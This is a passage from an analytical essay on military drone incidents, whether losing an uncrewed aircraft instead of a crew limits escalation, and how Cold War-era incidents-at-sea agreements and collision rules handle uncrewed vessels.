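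Iran said through the Tasnim news agency that the drone was a different model, a Shahed-129, on a routine and legal reconnaissance flight over international waters. It said the drone had sent back its pictures before Iran lost contact with it, for reasons still under investigation.

Ownership was never in doubt, but the other three questions were. The Shahed-139 resembles the American MQ-1 Predator and can probably carry small munitions, but this one is believed to have been unarmed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US F-35 Shoots Down Iranian Drone near Aircraft Carrier*. It is also unclear whether anyone was steering. Both models appear to have versions with satellite antennas, which would let a pilot in Iran control them at that distance, according to Binnie's *US Navy shoots down Iranian UAV approaching carrier*. Tasnim's statement that contact broke off could mean that the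 link failed earlier and left the drone on a stored route that happened to lead towards the carrier, or that the missile or gunfire ended contact.

The American rules call for demonstrated hostile intent, yet Hawkins described the drone's intent as unclear. These can be consistent if a commander may infer a threat from the whole situation, including a drone model that can carry weapons and its failure to turn away. Even so, the US military gave its uncertainty about the drone's mission as a reason for firing, which is how the commander in the worked example behaves when the threshold is low. The military might have been more patient with a crewed Iranian patrol plane on the same course, although a single incident cannot prove it.

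The surrounding events would have made the situation look more dangerous. The United States was building up forces near Iran and considering strikes. On the same day, Iranian boats and another drone threatened to board the American-flagged tanker *Stena Imperative* in the Strait of Hormuz. Hawkins's statement to TWZ puts the tanker incident hours after the shoot-down, while Binnie and Air & Space Forces Magazine put it before. If it came first, the carrier's crew may have had a new reason to expect trouble.

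Commanders do not always shoot in such cases. In November 2023 an Iranian drone came within about 1,500 yards of the carrier USS *Dwight D. Eisenhower* in the Persian Gulf, ignoring repeated calls and a notice telling drones to stay ten nautical miles away. The Navy called the approach unsafe and unprofessional but reported no shooting (Ziezulewicz, 2023, *Iranian drone ‘took unsafe action’ near carrier Dwight D. Eisenhower*). The crew had identified the drone by sight, and the Navy was not then preparing for a possible attack on Iran.

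The White House said on the day of the February shoot-down that talks with Iran later that week were still on. War began on 28 February, but there is no good reason to treat the loss of the drone as its cause, because the dispute behind the war was older. President Trump had considered striking Iran in January over its crackdown on protesters, and was threatening force if Iran did not accept limits on its nuclear programme.

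### The drone near the *Charles de Gaulle*

Later that month, while the French carrier *Charles de Gaulle* was visiting Malmö, Sweden, the Swedish naval vessel HMS *Rapp* detected a drone in the Øresund, the strait between Sweden and Denmark. The crew jammed the drone and then lost contact with it. It was about 13 kilometres from the carrier, according to *Swedish Navy intercepts suspected Russian drone nearing French aircraft carrier* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026). France said the carrier was never in danger.

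The main question in this case was who owned the drone. The Swedish defence minister, Pål Jonson, at first said only that it could be Russian, because a Russian military vessel was close by (Euronews, 2026). On 27 February the Swedish armed forces, Försvarsmakten, confirmed that it was Russian after analysing technical data. They said it had taken off from a Russian signals-intelligence ship, the *Zhigulevsk*, and had flown without permission. The Kremlin's spokesman had meanwhile called it "quite absurd" to blame Russia just because a Russian ship was nearby (Camino Gonzalez, 2026, *Sweden says Russian drone flew near French aircraft carrier*).

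The Swedes had unusually good evidence because their own ship was shadowing the *Zhigulevsk*, but they still needed a day or two to confirm the drone's origin. A crew that first detects a drone far from its launch point would have much less evidence. The announcement did not specify the drone's model or whether it carried a weapon.

Jamming let the Swedes respond without waiting for the answer and without firing. But jamming the control link of a remotely operated drone stops the operator from turning it around, and if the drone is programmed to fly on or climb when it loses the link, it may look more threatening than before.

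### Korean Air Lines 007

Routine surveillance can also endanger aircraft not involved in it. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin island, killing all 269 people on board. According to the *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* of the 1993 investigation by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, the plane had drifted north of its route soon after leaving Anchorage. It flew off course for more than five hours, apparently without its crew noticing, and crossed the Kamchatka peninsula and then Sakhalin.

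An American RC-135, a crewed, unarmed reconnaissance plane, had been circling off Kamchatka that night. Such flights were routine, and the Soviets regularly tracked them, according to a White House statement in the US State Department's *The Official Monthly Record of United States Foreign Policy* (1983). When an unidentified aircraft came from the same direction, Soviet air-defence staff assumed it was another RC-135.

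The people tracking the plane fitted later evidence to that assumption. When they lost radar contact near Kamchatka, they drew in a turn to the south, because earlier intruders had turned that way, and fighters set off towards the imagined track. Over Sakhalin, a fighter sent an electronic identification signal that only Soviet aircraft could answer, so the airliner did not reply. The airliner then climbed from 33,000 to 35,000 feet, which is routine on a long flight, but Soviet commanders interpreted the climb as evasion. Nobody called the crew on the international distress frequency. The fighter pilot fired his cannon and flashed his lights as a warning, but there is no sign that the airliner's crew noticed. Commanders still had some doubt about what the aircraft was, but they ran out of time to check because it was about to leave Soviet airspace.

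The US government at first rejected the idea that the Soviets had mistaken the airliner for a spy plane. The White House pointed out that the Boeing 747 and the American RC-135 had never come closer than about 75 nautical miles, that Soviet radar had tracked them separately, and that they look quite unlike each other. It also argued that American reconnaissance planes never entered Soviet airspace, so an aircraft that did was probably something else. Later evidence supports mistaken identity. In 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet*, an American intelligence report contradicted President Reagan's account. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* (2013) also concludes that the Soviets believed they were following a spy plane. ICAO's investigators agreed, but found that the Soviets had not made exhaustive efforts to identify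 the aircraft.

Regular patrols may therefore make surveillance aircraft safer while putting other aircraft at greater risk. The Soviets knew the RC-135s' habits and left these reconnaissance planes alone in international airspace, but that familiarity also made it easy for Soviet staff to take any large aircraft nearby for one. Drones make constant surveillance much easier. CSIS reports that American surveillance aircraft flew about nine times as many hours in 2016 as in 2002, while the hours flown by crewed aircraft stayed roughly constant. Defenders of a heavily watched coast get more practice at recognising surveillance craft, but they also have more reason to assume that an unknown aircraft is one.

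### The Chinese balloon of 2023

In early 2023 a large uncrewed Chinese balloon crossed Alaska, Canada and the continental United States before an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. The Pentagon said the balloon carried surveillance equipment but posed no physical threat to people on the ground. China said it was a civilian airship with limited steering, used mainly for weather research, and that the wind had blown it off course. Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, postponed a visit to Beijing.

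American officials had good reasons to doubt this explanation. The balloon had propellers and antennas, and it passed over Montana, where the United States keeps nuclear missiles. China gave its explanation only after the Pentagon had publicly disclosed the balloon. A second Chinese balloon was over Latin America at the same time, and Beijing said it too had strayed.

Any government in China's position would probably claim an accident, whether or not there had been one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a state says "it malfunctioned" after 95% of real faults and 90% of deliberate intrusions. An opponent who thought the two equally likely before hearing the claim should put the chance of a real fault at only 51%.

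Yet the balloon may have strayed by accident, as China claimed. American officials later told reporters that they had tracked it from its launch on Hainan island and that it might have been meant for Guam before the wind carried it north. In June 2023 the Pentagon said that the balloon had not collected intelligence while over the United States. Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said that September that it was a spy balloon, but that its motor could not overcome the winds at that height. If this is right, China's lie about the balloon's purpose made its true account of the accident harder to believe.

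Even an honest government would find it difficult to prove a malfunction. The best evidence would be the flight plan, the operators' commands and the craft's own records. Handing these over would reveal how the system worked and what it was for, and an opponent could suspect that they had been edited. Telling the other side about the fault before it notices the craft would be more persuasive, because a government planning an intrusion would be unlikely to announce it. But the owner would have to know that the craft was lost, and be willing to admit that it exists rather than hope nobody sees it.

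The episode also changed how American air defences treated the next unknown objects. Operators adjusted their radars to detect smaller and slower objects, and between 10 and 12 February fighters shot down three more, over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron. President Biden said a few days later that they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or research institutions.

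## Whether losing a machine instead of a crew limits escalation

On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside the Soviet Union. The pilot, Gary Powers, survived and went on trial, the American cover story collapsed, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev broke up two weeks later. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and an Air Force reserve officer, thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. The Soviets would have been embarrassed to admit that someone had violated their airspace, and with no pilot in prison the Americans could have kept quiet. That guess is untestable, but Lin-Greenberg has run tests of the theory behind it.

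### Remote-controlled restraint

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, calls this theory "remote-controlled restraint". It concerns how a state responds after losing an aircraft to an opponent, and it rests mainly on how much the state has lost and how angry the loss makes it.

When a drone is shot down, nobody dies, and the aircraft is often cheaper than a crewed one. An MC-12, a small crewed reconnaissance plane, costs about $17 million, while a comparable Predator drone costs just over $4 million. A government that has lost little has less reason to bomb the missile site responsible to prevent another attack, and it looks less weak if it doesn't retaliate.

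Losing a drone also provokes less anger than losing a crew. Angry people want to punish whoever wronged them, and experiments have found that they accept more risk to do it. Less angry leaders are therefore likely to be more careful about starting a conflict they can't stop.

A government can also stay silent about a lost drone much more easily than about a dead or captured pilot. Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), recounts that during the Cold War the United States generally refused to acknowledge the drones it lost over communist countries, even after its rivals had publicly displayed the wreckage.

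If the theory is right, a state should respond more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crew in the same circumstances. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones to spare. The theory covers only the owner's reaction to the loss, not the other side's reaction to the flight.

### The wargames

In late 2017 Lin-Greenberg randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. The scenario was a border dispute between two invented countries, Katunia and the American ally Dakastan. A Katunian missile had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. In otherwise identical scenarios, four teams learned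 that the aircraft was a remotely operated MQ-1 Predator, and the other three learned that it was an MC-12 and that its crew of four was dead.

None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes, and all three that lost a crew did.

All four drone teams still wanted to respond. One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions, planned fighter escorts for its drones, and warned that it would use force next time. A third raised the alert level of American forces and flew another reconnaissance mission, and the fourth staged a show of force near the disputed region. Of the three teams that lost a crew, two chose to strike Katunian military sites, and the third planned to attack only forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. Two of the three also decided to send troops into Katunia to recover the remains.

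Notes from the discussions show some of the reasons. Players who had lost a Predator joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." In the games where a crew was lost, an Army colonel announced that "The gloves are off." But most of the talk in both sets of games was about preventing the next attack, and only two of the three teams that lost a crew spoke of punishing Katunia. The games therefore support the argument from the size of the loss better than the argument from anger. Three of the four drone teams worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected.

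Seven games are too few for much statistical analysis, but a simple calculation indicates how strong the result is. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whatever they had lost, random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance of putting all three in the crewed games. If the team that would strike only to protect a recovery mission is not counted, the chance of the other two both being in crewed games is 1 in 7, which makes the result much weaker evidence.

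The design has other limits. The teams responded to a script, so Katunia never retaliated and the games show only a first response. The players came from the American military, while elected leaders may feel more pressure from the public. Lin-Greenberg had not run the games with foreign officers when he spoke to Military Times, though he said that a retired Chinese officer had talked about casualties much as Americans do. The Predator also had a pilot on the ground. The same reasoning might hold for an autonomous drone, which would be just as cheap and also have no crew aboard, but no game tested this, and Lin-Greenberg treats more autonomous drones as an open question.

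### What officers and the public chose in surveys

The wargames compared the loss of a drone with the loss of an aircraft whose crew died, so they cannot separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of having a crew aboard. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey that gave 158 American military officers a similar scenario and asked them to pick one of five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when its pilot survived.

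The dissertation gives a full breakdown of responses for two other samples, 78 officers and 1,609 members of the American public. Both groups read a scenario in which a rival shot down either a crewed U-2 or a Global Hawk drone in international airspace. The table gives the share who chose a show of force or an airstrike. The public figures combine versions of the scenario with a weak rival and a strong one.

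| What the rival shot down | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 81% (17 of 21) | 47% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 68% (13 of 19) | 50% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 53% (10 of 19) | 36% |
| Drone | 37% (7 of 19) | 20% |

Among officers, most of the gap between the top and bottom rows disappears when the pilot is rescued. The remaining difference is three people, too few to rely on. The public sample is large enough to show that people treat a crewed aircraft differently even when the crew survives. One explanation is that an opponent who fires at a crewed aircraft has shown it is willing to kill.

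The officers who read about the drone favoured a milder response on average, but four of the 19 still wanted to bomb the missile site.

### Real losses compared

Real cases are harder to interpret, because no two differ only in whether a crew was aboard. The pair Lin-Greenberg uses most comes from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a small drone near the Syrian border. American officials suspected it was Russian, but Moscow denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. In November, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, whose pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, imposed sanctions and took steps to stop its tourists visiting Turkey.

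The same two governments were involved a month apart, so this is good evidence that the crew mattered, but it is less clear why. Russia could deny owning the drone, but not the jet, because television stations had broadcast its fall. Rebels on the ground had also shot the pilot as he parachuted, which gave Russia a reason to bomb the rebels in particular. Russia's response was severe, but it did not attack Turkey's own forces.

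The two American cases are harder to fit to the theory. In April 1969 North Korean fighters shot down a US Navy EC-121, a crewed, unarmed reconnaissance plane, over the Sea of Japan, killing all 31 people aboard. President Nixon considered strikes but instead sent a large naval force and resumed the flights with fighter escorts. When Iran shot down an uncrewed Global Hawk in June 2019, President Trump ordered strikes, then called them off. The United States therefore came closer to using force over the drone than over the 31 deaths. But it was already fighting in Vietnam in 1969, which made a second war in Asia unattractive, while attacks on oil tankers near Iran had raised tensions in the weeks before June 2019.

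Even so, Trump's reasons for cancelling the strike match the theory well. He said he had been told that about 150 people might die, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of a drone. He also said that a crew aboard would have made "a big, big difference". The aircraft's price of about $130 million did not sway him, which suggests that the theory depends much more on lives than on money. Iran's forces may have made the same distinction. An Iranian commander said they had chosen not to fire at an American patrol plane flying nearby with 35 people aboard.

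On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper over international waters in the Black Sea. According to the US military, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and one hit its propeller, so its remote operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and blamed a sharp manoeuvre by the drone. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador and released video from the drone, but did not retaliate with force.

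But Britain had not retaliated either when a Russian fighter released a missile near one of its crewed RC-135s over the Black Sea in September 2022. Nobody was hurt, and Britain accepted Russia's explanation of a technical malfunction, paused its patrols, and then resumed them with fighter escorts. Britain and the United States both badly wanted to avoid war with Russia, so the absence of a crew may explain little of the American restraint in 2023.

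In two cases from 2017, the states involved had less at stake. In June, Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone, though it had tolerated earlier intrusions by crewed Iranian aircraft, and Iran made no public comment. *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis* (Woodhams and Borrie, 2018) describes how an unarmed Indian drone crossed the disputed border with China that December after a technical failure. China protested that India had invaded its airspace, and the two countries settled the matter through diplomats.

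Woodhams and Borrie, who wrote for the UN's disarmament research institute, also describe how Israel responded to drones entering its airspace. In July 2018 it struck Syrian army positions after a Syrian drone crossed into Israel. It had reacted the same way to an Iranian drone that February, before losing a crewed F-16. These cases don't contradict remote-controlled restraint, since the drones' owners did not start the bombing, but the theory leaves out the reaction of the government whose airspace is entered. That government may be angry about the intrusion, and the absence of a pilot does not lessen that anger.

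### Seized machines

When a state seizes a machine intact, the owner can try to get it back. On 15 December 2016 the USNS *Bowditch*, a civilian-crewed American survey ship, was collecting two unarmed underwater gliders in the South China Sea. A Chinese naval vessel sent a small boat and took one of them while the Americans watched from about 500 yards away and radioed for its return. Washington protested, Beijing said it had picked up an unknown object to protect passing ships, and the Chinese navy returned the glider five days after taking it.

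Iran twice tried to seize uncrewed Saildrone vessels that watch shipping for the US Navy. On the night of 29 August 2022, a ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guards took one in tow in the Persian Gulf. An American patrol ship and a helicopter followed, and the Iranians let it go after about four hours. Two days later, an Iranian frigate lifted two more out of the Red Sea. Two American destroyers closed in, and Iran returned the vessels the next morning, without their cameras, according to the US Navy. Iran said the vessels had endangered shipping.

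The machines were unarmed and all three incidents ended without shots, as the theory would predict. But a drone keeps crews out of danger only if nobody sends a crew to protect or recover it. In 2022 the Navy sent armed, crewed ships to get the Saildrones back, which brought the two sides' crews much closer together than they would otherwise have been. After Iran reportedly fired at an American Predator over the Gulf in 2012, the United States sent diplomatic notes and began escorting its Predators with crewed F-22 fighters.

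### Drone losses around the Iran war of 2026

American drone losses in 2026 far exceeded those in all the earlier cases, but most are weak evidence about escalation because the United States and Iran were already at war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* reports that Iran downed about ten MQ-9 Reapers within weeks of the fighting starting on 28 February, and that using Reapers had helped to keep crewed American fighters from being shot down. ABC News' *More than a dozen $16M Reaper drones have been destroyed* (2026) put the total above twelve by 17 March, including some that Iranian fire hit on the ground. These drones were remotely operated rather than autonomous, and many were armed and hunting missile launchers.

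The trade site Defence24 counted roughly 42 Reapers lost by early May, when the main American operation ended. In August Responsible Statecraft, citing the Washington Post, gave a total of 45, about a quarter of the pre-war fleet. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, but they suggest that losses slowed sharply once the bombing did. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an official said that an unspecified number of Reapers had crashed after losing their control links, so counting every loss as a shootdown would exaggerate how often Iran attacked them.

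The ceasefire that began in April offers better evidence, because each side then had to decide whether an incident was worth ending it. On 8 June Iran shot down an Apache, a crewed attack helicopter, according to the US military. Brennan (2026) reports in *Iran fires missiles, drones, US official confirms* that the next day Trump said it was very important to respond, American forces struck targets in Iran, and Iran fired missiles and drones in return before midnight.

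Other American strikes during the ceasefire had different stated reasons. Strikes on 25 May hit missile launch sites and boats that the military said were trying to lay mines, according to *US launches ‘self-defense’ strikes against Iran amid ongoing ceasefire* (Ceder, 2026). Strikes on 26 June followed an Iranian drone attack on a cargo ship, according to *U.S. strikes targets in Iran after Iranian drone attack on cargo ship* (CBS News, 2026). The Pentagon may have counted lost drones among its grievances, but it did not publicly give them as the reason for these strikes.

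Iran continued to claim drone shootdowns after the ceasefire frayed. Press TV's *IRGC Aerospace Force downs US MQ-9 drone over Ahvaz amid US escalations* (2026), an Iranian state report from July, presented one shootdown as defence against American aggression, so that loss belongs with the wartime ones. In September, American officials anonymously confirmed that Iran had brought down at least two MQ-1s within days, according to CBS News' *Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days* (2026). Iranian state television had already claimed one over the Strait of Hormuz, The Jerusalem Post noted. This fits the theory's point about silence, since Iran publicised the shootdown while the United States said as little as it could. The most recent claim, of an MQ-9 shot down over the strait on 18 November, should be treated with caution because it comes from the Iranian military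 through Russian state media, in Sputnik's *Iran Shoots Down US MQ‑9 Drone Over Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

The cases of the June helicopter and the drones weakly support Lin-Greenberg's view, because an Apache is an attack aircraft and Washington may have wanted a reason to strike Iran that week.

### Cheap losses and more flights

If losing a drone matters less than losing a crew, governments will send drones where they would not send people, and opponents will shoot at them more readily. The total risk of escalation may therefore grow even if each loss is less likely to cause it.

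Lin-Greenberg's own experiments support both parts of this objection. Officers and members of the public generally preferred sending drones to sending crewed aircraft or ground troops, and Lin-Greenberg concludes in the dissertation that drones let governments start operations they would otherwise avoid. But the public would rather risk troops on a mission that would succeed than send a drone on one likely to fail.

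Lin-Greenberg asked 78 officers how far they would go against an armed intruder approaching a base in the Middle East. Four of the 39 who read about a crewed Su-25 attack jet would have shot it down, compared with 20 of the 39 who read about a Shahed-129 drone. In a second set of wargames, teams facing a crewed intruder wondered whether the pilot was lost or defecting, while teams facing a drone tended to assume bad intent and skip steps such as warning shots.

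CNAS's *Game of Drones* describes an earlier wargame with similar results. Over two days in October 2015, four teams played twelve scenarios. State teams flew drones over rivals' territory where they might not have risked a pilot, and they readily shot down drones over their own.

The expected number of escalations is the number of flights, multiplied by the chance that an opponent shoots one down, multiplied by the chance that the loss leads to escalation. An increase in any of these can raise the total.

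| | Crewed | Uncrewed |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of being shot down | 0.2% | 2% |
| Expected losses | 0.2 | 20 |
| Chance that a loss escalates | 30% | 2% |
| Expected escalations | 0.06 | 0.4 |

The drones cause nearly seven times as many escalations as crewed aircraft, even though each drone loss is only one-fifteenth as likely to escalate as the loss of a crew. For the two to cause equal numbers of escalations, the chance that a drone loss escalates would have to fall to 0.06 ÷ 20, or 0.3%.

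The result depends mostly on whether drones replace crewed flights or add to them. If 100 drone flights replaced the 100 crewed ones, they would produce 0.04 expected escalations, a third fewer. On these figures, drones would produce more expected escalations than the crewed flights only if they flew more than 150 times. Some drones have replaced crewed flights, as the Reapers over Iran did, but operations that a government would have avoided without drones add to the total.

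An escalation that follows a drone loss may also be less severe. In the example, drones cause less total harm than crewed aircraft if their escalations are, on average, less than 15% as harmful as those that follow the loss of a crew. Lin-Greenberg would probably argue from this difference in severity. He accepts that losing drones instead of crews creates a "moral hazard" that tempts leaders into more confrontations, but he expects those confrontations to stay contained. Amer Alnajar, reviewing Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book on the subject, objects that it never combines "more frequent" and "less escalatory" into a judgment about overall violence.

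The surveys allow a rough version of that calculation, which multiplies the share of officers who would shoot down an intruder by the share who would bomb a missile site after such a loss. For drones this is 51% × 21%, or about 11%. For crewed aircraft whose pilot dies it is 10% × 57%, or about 6%. For the public the two products are nearly equal, at 2.9% and 2.5%. On the officers' answers, drones would be the more dangerous choice even if they flew no more often than crewed aircraft. I would not put much weight on this, as the two surveys described different situations and the drone figure rests on four officers. If the wargames' result were used instead, the product for drones would be zero, because no drone team chose strikes.

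Too few drone losses are on record to settle whether losing a machine instead of a crew limits escalation. If none of a given number of losses leads to escalation, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible escalation rate at about three divided by that number. Showing that the rate is below 0.3% would therefore take about 1,000 consecutive peacetime losses without escalation, and the peacetime cases above number fewer than ten. Governments also keep some losses quiet, probably the ones that led to nothing, so the public record may make drone losses look more dangerous than they are. However, the calculation assumes that losses are independent, and they may not be. An owner that tolerates one loss may not tolerate the tenth, and an opponent that has shot down nine drones without consequences has little reason to expect any for shooting down another.

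## The rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and what they assume about a crew

Most of the rules for military ships and aircraft that meet outside national waters date from the Cold War or follow agreements from that time. The officers who negotiated them had crewed ships and aircraft in mind.

In May 1967 the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier in the Norwegian Sea and then crashed, killing its crew. Crews often harassed each other by steering across another ship's path or pretending to attack it. The two navies also met more often as the Soviet fleet, once mainly a coastal force, grew rapidly from the mid-1960s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

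The Incidents at Sea Agreement began with a US proposal for talks in the spring of 1968, which the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The US Secretary of the Navy and the commander-in-chief of the Soviet navy signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It became the model for later agreements on how the ships and aircraft of different states should behave when they meet. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) classes it as a confidence-building measure, meaning one that makes military behaviour more predictable without limiting the size of anyone's forces.

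### What the 1972 agreement requires

Ships of the two navies must stay well clear of each other and must not hinder a formation or a ship launching aircraft. They may not aim weapons at the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine searchlights at their bridges. Aircraft may not practise attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to merchant ships. The agreement applies only beyond the territorial sea, the belt of up to 12 nautical miles that belongs to the coastal state, and covers submarines only on the surface.

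Under a separate rule for surveillance, a ship watching the other side's ships must keep far enough away to avoid a collision and must not "embarrass" them, which means hamper their movements. The US Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, explains that the ordinary traffic rules at sea do not fully account for surveillance. Those rules help ships pass each other safely, but a surveillance ship may want to stay close for days.

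According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the negotiators chose general rules of conduct over fixed distances for interceptions, on the understanding that they could return to the question. Experienced captains can work with general wording, but it is awkward to turn into software. A programmer can easily make a boat stay 500 metres away from a warship, but to implement a general rule, the programmer has to decide in advance which movements would hamper the warship's captain.

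The agreement also gave captains a shared code for announcing what they are about to do. The American version has about 50 signals, which a ship can send by flag, flashing light or radio. "RU2 - 5", for example, means that the ship will begin turning to port in about five minutes. Other signals warn of a steering failure, ask another ship for its course and speed, or confirm that a message was received and understood. The signal closest to covering uncrewed craft warns that unattached survey equipment is in the water in a given direction, and a nearby ship has to send it. The code has no signal for a boat that has nobody on board or has lost its control link.

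Officers of the two navies also meet every year to review incidents since their last meeting. An American commander who thinks a Russian ship has broken the agreement reports it promptly, then sends a chronology, a reconstruction on a chart and, ideally, video within 15 working days. In the meantime, the US Navy can raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché without making a diplomatic protest. The annual meetings do not try to settle political disputes, according to *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023), a paper for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. They continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The latest the paper records took place in May 2021, nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

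A companion agreement, in force since 1990, deals with dangerous military activities, including unintentional entry into the other side's territory. In principle that would cover a drone that strays over a border after losing its link. But the procedures depend on the two forces contacting each other by radio, and such a drone may be unable to answer.

### Whether incidents became rarer

John Lehman, the US Secretary of the Navy, said in 1985 that incidents had become much rarer since the 1960s and early 1970s, according to FAS. He gave no count, but he was campaigning for a much larger fleet to counter the Soviet navy, so he had little reason to praise it. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a "quiet success" in the title of an article that year. CNAS similarly concludes that the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did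 not end them.

The agreement probably deserves some of the credit for the drop in incidents. Better relations between the two governments might explain a drop in the early 1970s, but relations were poor again by the time Lehman spoke, and the Soviet fleet was larger than in the 1960s. Both changes should have produced more incidents.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did not stop deliberate contact. On 12 February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped the American cruiser USS *Yorktown* and destroyer USS *Caron* in the Black Sea, causing minor damage. The American ships had entered waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed, to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a territorial sea if they do not threaten the coastal state. The Soviet ships had warned by radio that they had orders to strike. CNAS cites Soviet "shouldering" in the 1980s as a violation of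 the agreement, but this case is weak evidence of a violation because the agreement did not apply inside the territorial sea. The two governments resolved their disagreement about the law of passage in a joint statement in 1989.

The episode also shows how much a crew can communicate. The Americans knew who was about to hit them and why, so they had little reason to mistake the collision for the start of an attack. If an uncrewed boat had hit the *Yorktown* without communicating, the captain would have had to work out whether it was a warning, a malfunction or an attack.

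### The collision regulations

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, adopted in 1972 and in force since 1977, are the traffic rules for ships. They bind the states that have joined and apply to all vessels on the high seas, including warships. When two powered vessels are crossing, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other normally keeps its course and speed. Powered vessels also give way to sailing vessels, to most vessels that are fishing, and to vessels "not under command", meaning that an exceptional problem prevents them from manoeuvring properly.

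These rules can produce odd results for uncrewed craft. A Saildrone under sail would probably count as a sailing vessel, so a powered warship would normally have to keep out of its way. A motor-driven boat that cannot steer itself after losing its link might count as not under command. It would then have to show two red lights, one above the other, which it could do only if someone had programmed it to.

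A vessel is any watercraft that can serve as transport, whether or not it has a crew. A large drone boat almost certainly qualifies, but a small glider that carries only its own instruments might not. However, the rules for avoiding collisions assume that a person is making decisions. *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* (Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues, 2025), a review from the US Naval Postgraduate School, identifies four rules that cause difficulty. Rule 2 makes the owner, master and crew responsible for complying. Rule 5 requires a proper look-out "by sight and hearing" and by other available means. Rule 8 covers action to avoid a collision, and Rule 18 covers which vessel gives way to which.

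The look-out rule is the most disputed. People now accept radar as a form of seeing and loudspeakers as a form of hearing, so Fletcher and colleagues think a remote operator with good sensors could reasonably serve as the look-out. But courts have held that relying too heavily on technology is poor seamanship, and according to the review they are likely to judge a remote operator by the same standard as a sailor on the bridge. The pilot in the Lake Erie collision would probably have failed that standard because the cameras were off.

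### The 2014 code and the US-China memoranda

In April 2014 officers from more than 20 navies, including those of the United States and China, agreed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea at a meeting in Qingdao. The code contains radio procedures, signals and a list of actions that captains should avoid, such as aiming weapons or fire-control radar at another ship. Anthony and colleagues point out that nobody measures compliance, and that China and the Southeast Asian states had held only one joint exercise using the code, in 2018. The code does not cover coastguards, although they cause many of the incidents in the South China Sea. Singapore proposed extending it to them in 2016. Its Southeast Asian neighbours did not object, but China resisted.

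China and the United States added their own rules for ships in a November 2014 memorandum and for aircraft in a September 2015 supplement. Both documents rely heavily on the collision regulations and the Qingdao code. The 2015 rules also advise military aircrew to avoid rude language and unfriendly gestures, which makes sense only if each pilot can see or hear the other.

Chinese warships have several times come dangerously close to American ships since then, according to CNAS. In 2023, Anthony and colleagues still regarded encounters between aircraft as an unsolved problem, and cited an American complaint that a Chinese fighter had flown unsafely near a crewed surveillance plane in December 2022. Under a 1998 agreement, the two countries had a yearly forum for discussing such incidents. China cancelled its meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited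 Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. CNAS thinks Beijing treats military contact as a reward for good behaviour, so contact is most likely to be missing when it would be most useful. The American and Soviet navies, by contrast, kept meeting through the tense early 1980s.

| Rules | Legal force | Whom they cover | Position on uncrewed craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision regulations (1972) | Binding | All vessels on the high seas | Include craft that count as vessels, but assume a look-out |
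| Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Binding | American and Russian naval ships and military aircraft | Defines aircraft as "manned" and warships as having a crew |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (2014) | Voluntary | Navies that choose to use it | No special provisions |
| US-China memoranda (2014 and 2015) | Not legally binding | American and Chinese military ships and aircraft | No special provisions |

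The 1972 agreement may cover some uncrewed ships. The British-Soviet version of 1986, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement concerning the Prevention of Incidents at Sea beyond the Territorial Sea* (1987), defines a warship by its commander and disciplined crew, as the American one does. But it also covers auxiliary ships belonging to the armed forces and sets no crew requirement for them, so an uncrewed supply vessel could plausibly qualify as an auxiliary.

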